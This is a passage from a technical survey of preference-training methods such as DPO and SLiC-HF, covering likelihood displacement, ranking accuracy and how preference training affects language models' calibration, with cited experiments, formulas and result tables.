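This happens because DPO rewards growth in the preferred answer's lead relative to the reference model, and the lead has to grow by c before the two answers are equally likely. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1, a pair with c = 2 is ranked correctly once its loss falls to 0.60. The loss has to fall to 0.13 for a pair with c = 20, and to 0.00005 for one with c = 100. At a loss of 0.3, only the first pair is ranked correctly.

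Real data contain worse cases. In one dialogue, a user asks about VPN services and decides to check a review site. The preferred reply is a long paragraph on how to compare providers, and the rejected one is "You're welcome," though the rater may have been wrong. Before DPO, Pythia 2.8B gave the short reply a log-probability lead of 457.6. With β = 0.1, the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ for the model to rank the pair correctly. The loss at the best checkpoint, averaged over three runs, was 3.05. This is above the starting value of 0.69, so training had on average pushed the pair in the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues found that hard pairs like this one were much longer than easy ones.

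### Losses without a reference term

This theorem has no counterpart for SLiC-HF. SLiC-HF's hinge loss is at most δ exactly when the model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the other answer. That threshold is the same for every pair, regardless of the starting model's preferences. Unlike DPO's loss, the hinge loss is also zero for pairs that already meet the margin δ.

SLiC-HF should therefore correct more rankings than DPO. BRIO's large gain in ranking accuracy is some evidence for this, since its loss also has no reference term. But BRIO learned from word overlap instead of human preference, so its result may not apply to SLiC-HF.

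Dropping the reference term also doesn't shrink the log-likelihood gap that a model must close to rank answers correctly. In the VPN example, a model trained with the hinge would still have to close a gap of 457.6 units. Most of that gap probably comes from length, so closing it would mean making long replies far more probable in general. The sample-rank recipe has this problem less often, because both summaries come from the same model and tend to be similar in length.

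Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the reference term becomes weaker. With d as the preferred answer's lead under the model in training, they used the loss

−log σ(β(d + γc))

and varied γ from 0 to 2. Ordinary DPO has γ = 1, and γ = 0 removes the reference model. They trained Pythia 2.8B with each setting and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its answers. Near the starting weights, models with higher ranking accuracy also had higher win rates. Further away, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. With γ at 1.25 or more, the two moved together.

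The same thing happened within an ordinary DPO run. Ranking accuracy and win rate improved together at first and then diverged, even though the loss on test data was still falling. Chen and colleagues suspect that increasing the lead too much damages the writing ability the model gained in pretraining.

The setting γ = 0 is the closest available stand-in for SLiC-HF, but only a rough one, because its logistic loss never reaches zero and it has no cross-entropy term. The hinge loss's cutoff and the cross-entropy term should both keep SLiC-HF closer to its starting point, though nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them. The direct recipe did show a similar symptom, as its summaries kept getting longer while the hinge loss fell as intended. A good ranking of stored pairs is not enough to tell when training should stop.

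### Why preferred answers can lose probability

A model can also rank a pair correctly while both answers become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-likelihood of the preferred answers falls along with the preference loss. It calls the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

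Their simplest experiment trained models on one prompt at a time, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and used one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts, and variants of "Yes" were among the words that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability went to the same word with different capitalization or spacing.

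Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can raise the probability of "Yes" because of how the output layer computes scores. The layer stores a vector for every token, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector with the current hidden state. Training on a pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. If the vectors had only one dimension, agreement, with "Yes" at 2, "No" at −2 and "Never" at −3, the difference between "No" and "Never" would be +1, which points toward agreement. A step of that size would change the scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by +2, −2 and −3. "No" would gain 1 on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" would gain 4 on "No" and 5 on "Never". In a real model, the token vectors also change, which works partly in favour of "No".

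For longer answers, similarity between the two is again the main cause. The earlier formula for one update showed that the preferred answer loses probability when g⁺·g⁻ exceeds ‖g⁺‖², where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two log-likelihoods. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement. Razin and colleagues derive a related score that is cheaper to compute because it needs no gradients. With H⁺ and H⁻ as the sums of the hidden states for the tokens of each answer, it is

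CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

CHES stands for centered hidden embedding similarity. The researchers sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took five groups of 512 pairs from the lowest to the highest, and trained a separate model on each. In every model tested, the preferred answers lost more probability when the group's score was higher. In the lowest groups, they gained probability. Edit distance, an earlier suggestion for finding such pairs, did not predict the losses.

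Yuan and colleagues traced the effect to individual words. They trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, with the correct label as the preferred answer. When the answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred answer became more likely. When both continued with the same words, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement", the preferred answer became less likely, and a longer shared ending made its probability fall further. According to their analysis, the training effects on words before the point of difference cancel out, and the differing word in the preferred answer becomes more likely. After that point, the two answers contain the same words in nearly the same context, so making those words less likely in the rejected answer also makes them less likely in the preferred one.

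Yuan and colleagues' proof for single words treats the hidden states as fixed, and Razin and colleagues prove that a preferred word cannot lose probability under this assumption. The result is consistent with the "No" and "Never" experiment because displacement with one-word answers can occur only if the hidden states change, as they do in ordinary training.

The most worrying result is that training a model to prefer refusals can make it refuse unsafe requests less often. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, then trained each model with DPO to prefer refusals. The refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. Both models were already fairly cautious, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another shifted probability toward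 compliance.

Their theory also covers the plain hinge loss, although their experiments used DPO and IPO. The hinge's cutoff limits the damage somewhat. But the sample-rank recipe pairs summaries of the same post by the same model, which are likely to be similar, so SLiC-HF probably depends on its other safeguard, the cross-entropy term.

### How a cross-entropy term counters displacement, and other remedies

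If the target of the cross-entropy term is the preferred answer, the term multiplies that answer's gradient by 1 + λ. While the hinge is active, the two answers move in the intended directions under these conditions:

- The preferred answer gains if g⁺·g⁻ < (1 + λ)‖g⁺‖².
- The rejected answer loses if (1 + λ)g⁺·g⁻ < ‖g⁻‖².

A larger λ makes the first condition easier to meet, and it makes the second harder to meet if the gradients point in similar directions. In the earlier example, ‖g⁺‖² was 4, ‖g⁻‖² was 9 and g⁺·g⁻ was 5. The preferred answer becomes more probable only if λ is above 0.25, and the rejected one becomes less probable only if λ is below 0.8. With a λ of 1, both become more probable.

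Once the pair meets the margin, only the cross-entropy term remains. This term helps keep the preferred answer's probability from falling, but it can also shrink that answer's lead over the rejected one. In the same example, each step raises the preferred log-likelihood by 4λ and the rejected one by 5λ, in units of the learning rate, so the lead shrinks until the hinge becomes active again.

In practice, the protective term does keep the preferred answer's likelihood from falling. On the Reddit summaries, Yuan and colleagues found that the preferred log-likelihood rose with SLiC-HF and with three other losses that have such a term, but fell with DPO. In the safety experiment, adding a cross-entropy term to DPO prevented the drop in refusals. The refusal rate rose by more than it did with the cross-entropy term when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity,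 measured by a length-corrected version of their score. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results.

Displacement isn't always worth preventing. Razin and colleagues point out that preference training often improves general helpfulness, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting. Liu and colleagues' Reddit experiments fit this view, since changing the weight of the cross-entropy term made little difference.

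Later remedies mostly weaken the push on the rejected answer. DPO-Shift (2025) does so for all pairs alike. Gradient-Gated DPO, which Mouiche and Bahi proposed in 2026, does so only for rejected answers that are already very improbable. It multiplies the rejected answer's part of the DPO loss by

σ(50 × (s − 0.1))

where s is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The factor is 0.99 at s = 0.2, 0.5 at s = 0.1 and 0.02 at s = 0.02. Mouiche and Bahi reason that pushing down an answer the model would never write teaches it little, while the probability that this frees tends to collect on whatever text was already the most likely.

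They compared the methods on Pythia-410M, a small model, with Anthropic's dialogues. The table shows changes in log-likelihood relative to the model after SFT:

| Method | Preferred answer's lead | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extended SFT, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
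| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gradient-Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The two methods with the largest leads also lowered the probability of unrelated answers the most, so a large lead does not show that training went well. IPO and Gradient-Gated DPO reached the same lead with different side effects. The second row shows that longer supervised training before DPO does not replace a supervised term during DPO.

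### Likelihood and quality in tuned models

Even perfect training with DPO or RLHF would not make likelihood a pure measure of quality. In logarithms, the optimum that the two methods share is

log P*(y | x) = log P_ref(y | x) + r(x, y) ÷ β − log Z(x)

A high starting likelihood can therefore outweigh a higher reward. Suppose β is 0.1 and one answer's reward is 1 higher, but the other answer's log-likelihood started 15 higher. The better answer gains 10 on the other and is still behind by 5. Subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood would recover the right order, as many evaluations of DPO do. Chen and colleagues prefer to compare the plain likelihoods because those determine what the model writes.

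*A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) applies this relationship to sampled text. Long answers sampled from a model tend to have fairly similar log-likelihoods under that model. If the left side of the equation hardly varies, answers with higher reward must have lower log-likelihood under the original model. With β = 0.1, each extra unit of reward lowers that log-likelihood by ten units. The paper shows that, across sets of texts sampled from a tuned model, higher average reward goes with lower average likelihood under the model before tuning, and that the sampling method determines the balance between the two. Judging a tuned model's answers by their probability under the original model could therefore favour the worse ones.

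SLiC-HF has a different optimum, and its ranking loss acts on the plain likelihoods. Training likelihoods directly can work well in translation, where those of Wu, Lei and Monz's calibrated model tracked expert ratings better than a specialized quality model did. Summaries leave more freedom in content and length, and SLiC-NLI's likelihoods matched the entailment scores only weakly even after this training.

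## Does preference training make a model's confidence more reliable?

Neither the 2022 SLiC paper nor the SLiC-HF paper reports an expected calibration error (ECE), so neither shows how far to trust an answer to which the trained model assigns high probability. The closest evidence is from BRIO, whose token-level ECE fell with training, but BRIO learned from word overlap rather than human preference. The post-training studies below cover RLHF, DPO and related methods but not SLiC-HF, so they apply to it only by analogy. Most find that confidence becomes less reliable after preference training, though this can often be corrected.

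### Log loss as a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule penalizes a predicted probability based on the outcome. It is proper if predicting the true probability gives the lowest average penalty. Log loss, the negative log-likelihood used in pretraining and SFT, is proper.

Take a large group of similar questions with two possible answers, A and B. A is right 70% of the time, and nothing in the questions shows which ones are the exceptions. If a model gives A the probability q on all of them, its average log loss is

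−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

| Probability given to A | Average log loss | Average Brier score | Share of sampled answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.70 |

The log loss and the Brier score are both lowest at 0.7, where confidence matches accuracy. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that it is a proper scoring rule, unlike ECE. Reinforcement learning maximizes the value in the last column if every right answer earns a reward of 1. That value keeps rising until the model always answers A, and the model is then certain but wrong 30% of the time.

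In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to the meaning of whole answers. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a total probability of 0.7 across all phrasings, on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Scaling down the probabilities of those phrasings so that they total 0.6 would lower the log loss by about 0.02 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that confidence matches accuracy perfectly if and only if no such adjustment lowers the loss.

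It is an assumption that training finds all such easy improvements, though partial proofs and a good deal of experimental evidence support it. The model must also be able to predict, before its first word, how its answers to the question will be distributed. That is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but much less so for a problem that takes a page of working.

### What a preference loss rewards

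DPO's logistic loss is also a log loss, but it predicts a rater's choice. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) write in *Know When You're Wrong* that DPO fits preference probabilities, not output probabilities. A model could predict raters' choices perfectly and still assign almost any probability to true answers. The hinge loss in SLiC-HF is not proper even for the rater's choice, because the same lead minimizes it whether the majority of raters is narrow or wide.

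The problem would remain even if raters always picked the right answer. In the example above, 70% of the pairs would favour A. If A and B were the only possible texts, the hinge loss would give A a probability of 0.73 with a margin of 1 and 0.99995 with a margin of 10, regardless of the size of the majority. DPO with β = 0.1 and a reference model that assigns equal probability to both answers would give A a probability of 0.9998.

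Real raters add another source of error because they reward what they like. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research finding that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right ones that sound hesitant. If raters have the same tendency, preference pairs will sometimes teach a model to prefer wrong answers that sound confident.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, 2025) attribute overconfidence to what they call preference collapse. After training on a pair of answers, the model gives the preferred one a larger share of their combined probability than the share of people who prefer it. They argue that the same effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is correct.

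The cross-entropy term in SLiC-HF is an ordinary log loss and might counteract some of this. But it pulls the model's probabilities toward how often a summary appears as a reference or a tournament winner, which is different from how often a summary is correct.

### Four kinds of confidence

Studies of calibration measure different things under the same name:

| Kind of confidence | How to obtain it |
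|---|---|
| Token | Read off the probability of one token, such as an option letter or "Yes" |
| Whole sequence | Multiply the probabilities of all tokens in the answer |
| Meaning | Sample many answers and count how many agree in meaning |
| Stated | Ask the model to write down how sure it is |

A model can be well calibrated by one of these measures and poorly calibrated by another. People reading a chatbot's answer see only its stated confidence and any hedging in the text, while software with access to the probabilities can use the other measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than the raw probabilities in instruction-tuned models. SLiC-HF trains the likelihood of whole sequences, but the measurements below mostly concern tokens and meanings.

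Even small choices within one kind of confidence measure matter. On yes/no reading questions, Xie and colleagues used the raw probability of Gemma 3 4B's answer as its confidence, which gave an AUROC of 0.457, worse than guessing. Dividing by the total probability of the two permitted answers raised the same model's AUROC to 0.788. The division corrected for the probability that had gone to tokens that were not valid answers.

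### Measurements across training stages

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tracked LLaMA-7B's token confidence from pretraining through instruction tuning (SFT on requests and responses) to PPO. The three test tasks were continuing ordinary text, producing the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and choosing the option letter in MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Instruction tuning generally raised ECE, and it harmed calibration most with Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples. PPO caused no significant further increase.

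PPO may still harm calibration. Zhu and colleagues started from the Alpaca model, whose calibration had already suffered, and used a reward model trained on rankings by GPT-4 rather than by people. They also ran PPO with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA had prevented most of the damage to calibration in their instruction-tuning runs.

The log-loss argument applies only to data like the training data, and only to a model that has not begun to overfit. Three passes over a narrow set of examples may break both conditions, which could explain why instruction tuning harms calibration even though it uses log loss. Zhu and colleagues found that ECE grew with more passes, and that a more varied, human-written set did less harm. Nakkiran and colleagues give a similar explanation for the overconfidence of some image classifiers, which developers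 often keep training after the loss on test data has started to rise.

Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question and having another language model group the free-form ones that meant the same thing. Confidence was the share of answers in the largest group, and the answer counted as correct if that group was right. They compared the base Mistral 7B model with a version after SFT and a version after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Since the DPO model was built on the same SFT recipe, this is fairly direct evidence that DPO worsens calibration, though it comes from a single model family.

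Their wider survey covers more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. Base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the small ones were about as good as the large ones. Chat models were often overconfident. Base models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On school mathematics problems, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples agreed on it.

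Xie and colleagues compared training methods on the same data. They started from the released chat version of Qwen3 4B and continued training it with SFT, GRPO or DPO. On four classification tasks, the confidence was the probability of the chosen label. On three tasks with free-form answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The figures are averages over the seven tasks:

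| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released chat model | 78.18 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Further SFT | 82.00 | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| Further GRPO | 80.58 | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| Further DPO | 81.28 | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of the model's confidence, but both lowered ECE. The experiment started from a released model that had already gone through GRPO, so it had no undamaged baseline. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when confidence is nearly always high. GRPO's 2.4-point gain in accuracy is about enough to explain its 0.028 drop in ECE, but higher accuracy explains only two thirds of DPO's drop. DPO did make the model's confidence somewhat worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

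This test used artificial preference pairs. The preferred answer was the SFT target, and the rejected one was a random wrong label or, for mathematics and trivia, an empty string. A model can't learn about plausible mistakes from an empty string, which may be why DPO's AUROC on school mathematics fell from 0.773 to 0.629. On the classification tasks, however, the pairs were close to what raters would produce if they always chose the right answer, and the model still became far too confident.

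The yes/no reading questions show this clearly. Xie and colleagues sorted each model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. In the second-lowest group, the SFT model had an average confidence of 0.755 and was right 75.2% of the time. The DPO model had an average confidence of 1.000 in its second-lowest group but was right only 75.8% of the time.

There is little public evidence on how preference training affects calibration in the leading commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-4 report documented the effect of RLHF on calibration, but later releases did not include this information.

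### Temperature scaling

The remedy that takes the least work is temperature scaling, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It divides the model's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. Suppose there are two options and A's score is 5 higher than B's. A's probability is 0.993 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 2.5. A stays ahead at any temperature, so accuracy does not change. Developers choose T on questions with known answers, usually by minimizing the log loss.

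Kadavath and colleagues tested this in 2022 on a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its token confidence looked very unreliable, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. They also point to earlier work on gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. Both findings suggest that RLHF had mainly sharpened the probabilities and left the information in them intact. Kadavath and colleagues call this a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning could damage the model's confidence in ways that adjusting the temperature would not fix.

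Xiao and colleagues give figures for four newer models of seven or eight billion parameters, three trained with DPO and one, Vicuna, that they class as an RLHF model. Confidence is the probability of the chosen option letter. They fitted the remedies on 3,000 questions from three datasets, then tested on other questions from the same datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions from outside them. The table gives ECE for the original models, for temperature scaling, and for their own method of calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT):

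| Model | Same datasets: original | Temperature | CFT | ARC: original | Temperature | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the error on familiar datasets. On ARC, the fitted temperature worked better for Vicuna than it had on the familiar datasets, but it hardly helped for Olmo 2.

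Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, set out to fix this poor transfer. They suspect that one number is too crude, that a model with fixed weights may have no temperature that suits every subject, and that fitting to labelled answers ties the result to one dataset. Their method, CALM, gives every token i its own temperature τᵢ and shift lᵢ, so that its probability is proportional to

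exp(zᵢ ÷ τᵢ + lᵢ)

where zᵢ is the raw score. CALM then adjusts the weights and the temperatures together. An inner step trains the weights with log loss on labelled questions. An outer step changes the temperatures and shifts to increase the entropy of the predictions on held-out questions, which means spreading the probability more evenly, and needs no labels.

The push toward higher entropy doesn't stop once the model is well calibrated. Without the inner log loss to limit it, it would eventually make the model equally unsure of everything. Jin and colleagues report good calibration on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, with the clearest advantage outside the training domain. The method assumes that the model is overconfident, so it would be unsuitable for base models reasoning step by step, which Nakkiran and colleagues found to be underconfident.

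### Further training with log loss

CFT continues training the finished model with log loss on the correct option letters. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so the training again penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Xiao and colleagues found that CFT sharply reduced overconfidence on wrong answers and slightly increased it on right ones. In the table above, CFT has the lowest ECE for every model on familiar datasets. On ARC, it is clearly ahead for Olmo 2 and Mistral, but only level with temperature scaling for Llama and behind temperature scaling for Vicuna.

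CFT did little harm to answer quality. GPT-4 preferred the CFT version's answers to the original's between 46% and 62% of the time. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on UltraFeedback, ranking accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.6% for Llama, from 74.9% to 75.9% for Olmo 2 and from 70.7% to 71.2% for Mistral, and stayed at about 23% for Vicuna. Confidence calibration improved a great deal while rank calibration barely changed, so improving one doesn't seem to require giving up the other.

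A second version, RCFT, also trains on the text of the questions. It raised Llama's accuracy on the familiar datasets from 62% to 83%, but on ARC it did no better than CFT. Because this training tends to restore overconfidence, RCFT adds a penalty. At each round it groups the questions by the model's confidence, measures the accuracy of each group, and pulls the group's confidence toward that accuracy. Llama's ECE was 0.090, better than the original model's 0.195 but much worse than CFT's 0.024. Xiao and colleagues see this as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. In their theory, a model can be perfectly calibrated without performing worse only until its accuracy reaches a threshold, which they cannot yet calculate.

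Xie and colleagues made a similar repair with an SFT run that cut average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. For mathematics and trivia, they trained on the model's own correct answers. Training on the worked solutions supplied with the mathematics dataset cut accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, whereas training on the model's own solutions raised it to 94.6%. The training data came from the same seven tasks as the test and included examples of judging answers as correct or incorrect, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks.

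### Merging with the base model

If the base model was well calibrated, it is also possible to move the tuned model's weights part of the way back toward the base model's. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, blend the weights of a base model with those of its released chat version. A coefficient λ sets the mixture, from 0 (only the base model) to 1 (only the chat model). This requires no training and can run without a GPU.

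Across seven Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, the chat versions were much worse calibrated than the base versions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, ECE was between 0.02 and 0.07 for the base versions and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the chat versions, although accuracy differed by at most three points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% in the base versions to over 90% in the chat versions. These comparisons cover everything developers do after pretraining, so they do not show how much of the harm comes from preference training.

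Merging recovered much of the loss. For Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, a mixture with λ = 0.7 had an ECE of 0.065, versus 0.320 for the chat model. Its accuracy was 33.0%, higher than the base model's 31.5% and the chat model's 29.1%. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, λ = 0.9 lowered ECE from 0.198 to 0.074 and left accuracy about the same. For the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models on MMLU-Pro, the best mixtures beat the chat versions by more than four points.

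The best λ varies by task, so these figures are for well-chosen mixtures, although Hu and colleagues report that 0.5 is a reasonable default. As the base model's share grew, the merged models followed instructions less well and their output became more toxic. The method also requires both sets of weights, so it can't be used with models available only through an online service.

### Rewards that score calibration

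The remedies so far correct a model that is already miscalibrated. Reinforcement learning can instead include calibration in the reward from the start. Some methods ask the model to state its confidence and reward it when that confidence matches its accuracy. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, found that a Llama 3.1 8B model trained this way stated quite different confidence scores in responses that gave the same answer.

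Their own method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), rewards agreement between sampled answers if they are right and disagreement if they are wrong. GRPO already samples a group of answers to each question, eight in their experiments. Let Q be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let a be the share of the other seven answers with the same meaning. The calibration reward is

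Q × a + (1 − Q) × (1 − a)

Suppose three of the eight answers are right and five are wrong. Each right answer agrees with two of the other seven and gets 2/7, or 0.29. If the five wrong answers are all the same, each disagrees with three of the other seven and gets 3/7, or 0.43. If the wrong answers all differ, each disagrees with all seven and gets 1. The model therefore learns to vary its wrong answers, which makes agreement between samples a sign of a correct answer.

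This reward alone doesn't encourage correct answers, because eight different wrong answers would all get the maximum. Yu and colleagues therefore add it to the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer, and increase its weight during training as correct answers become more common. To get a confidence score after training, they sample answers, group them by meaning and calculate e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the groups. The score is 1 if all answers agree, 0.5 if they split evenly between two meanings and 0.125 if eight answers all differ.

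They trained three models on 10,000 questions from one dataset and tested them on that dataset and three others. The table gives averages over the four:

| Training | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Qwen ECE | Qwen AUROC | Mistral ECE | Mistral AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.173 | 0.747 | 0.259 | 0.788 | 0.201 | 0.743 |
| Correctness reward only | 0.186 | 0.767 | 0.258 | 0.782 | 0.206 | 0.748 |
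| Rewarding Doubt (stated confidence) | 0.197 | 0.777 | 0.122 | 0.760 | 0.133 | 0.802 |
| RLCR (stated confidence) | 0.163 | 0.702 | 0.199 | 0.703 | 0.184 | 0.675 |
| CSR | 0.108 | 0.834 | 0.111 | 0.868 | 0.130 | 0.805 |

CSR has the best figures for all three models, but the methods aren't all scored the same way. The two stated-confidence methods are scored on the confidence the model wrote, and the others on how far its samples agreed. For Mistral, Rewarding Doubt nearly matches CSR, but its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 55%, while CSR's stayed at 67%. Training on correctness alone (second row) hardly changed ECE, which is surprising given the theory.

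Like SLiC-HF, CSR compares answers to the same prompt, yet it improved AUROC, which compares answers across prompts. This is probably because CSR trains on whether answers are right, and because agreement between samples runs from 0 to 1 on every prompt, whereas log-likelihoods depend on length and wording. CSR needs a way to check each answer, which exists for trivia questions but not for summaries of Reddit posts.

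### Abstaining from doubtful answers

One practical use of confidence is selective generation, in which a system withholds answers below some cutoff. The right cutoff depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and abstaining is worth 0. Answering pays off only if the probability p of being right satisfies

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

With c = 1 the cutoff is 0.5, and with c = 9 it is 0.9. Most benchmarks score models with c = 0, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite this as a reason training encourages confident guesses.

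A calibrated score can be used directly in this formula. Developers can also use a score that only ranks answers well to decide when the model should abstain, but they need answers already marked right or wrong to find the cutoff, and they have to find it again whenever the questions change.

An experiment by Xie and colleagues shows what calibration adds. Their system answered trivia questions from memory and, if its confidence was below the cutoff, looked up documents and tried again. This is not quite abstaining, but it depends on the same decision. They compared the released Qwen3 4B with the version repaired by SFT. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy over never looking anything up:

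| Cutoff | Released model: questions looked up | Gain | After SFT: questions looked up | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.0% | 9.09 | 1.6% | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 29.0% | 10.24 | 57.6% | 18.75 |
| 0.9 | 30.6% | 10.62 | 83.5% | 19.66 |
| Always look up | 100% | 17.77 | 100% | 19.75 |

The released model's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so moving the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference. After SFT, moving the cutoff had more effect, and at 0.7 the system got 95% of the possible gain from 58% of the lookups. SFT improved the ordering less. When both models looked up about a fifth of the questions, the gain was 8.3 points after SFT and 7.9 before.

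Sequence likelihood, the quantity that SLiC-HF trains, is a weak basis for deciding which outputs to withhold. Ren and colleagues found it worse than guessing for PaLM 2 on questions about misconceptions. With summaries, a fixed cutoff on total log-likelihood would mostly withhold the long ones. Dividing by length would help with that, but even SLiC-NLI's likelihoods were only loosely correlated with entailment scores across documents, and dividing by length wouldn't fix this.

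Asking the model to judge its own answer is usually more promising. Kadavath and colleagues had a 52-billion-parameter model estimate the probability that each of its answers was true. The answers it rated above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general, and the gap widened with model size. The estimates were poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples, which made them reasonably good. Showing the model several of its other answers to the same question also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

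To have the model withhold summaries when its confidence is below a cutoff, developers would first have to define a bad summary, for instance as one with a claim that the source doesn't support. They would then need summaries that people had judged by this standard, both to set the cutoff and to check that it works for new kinds of documents. Preference pairs can't be used for this because they don't record how good either summary is.
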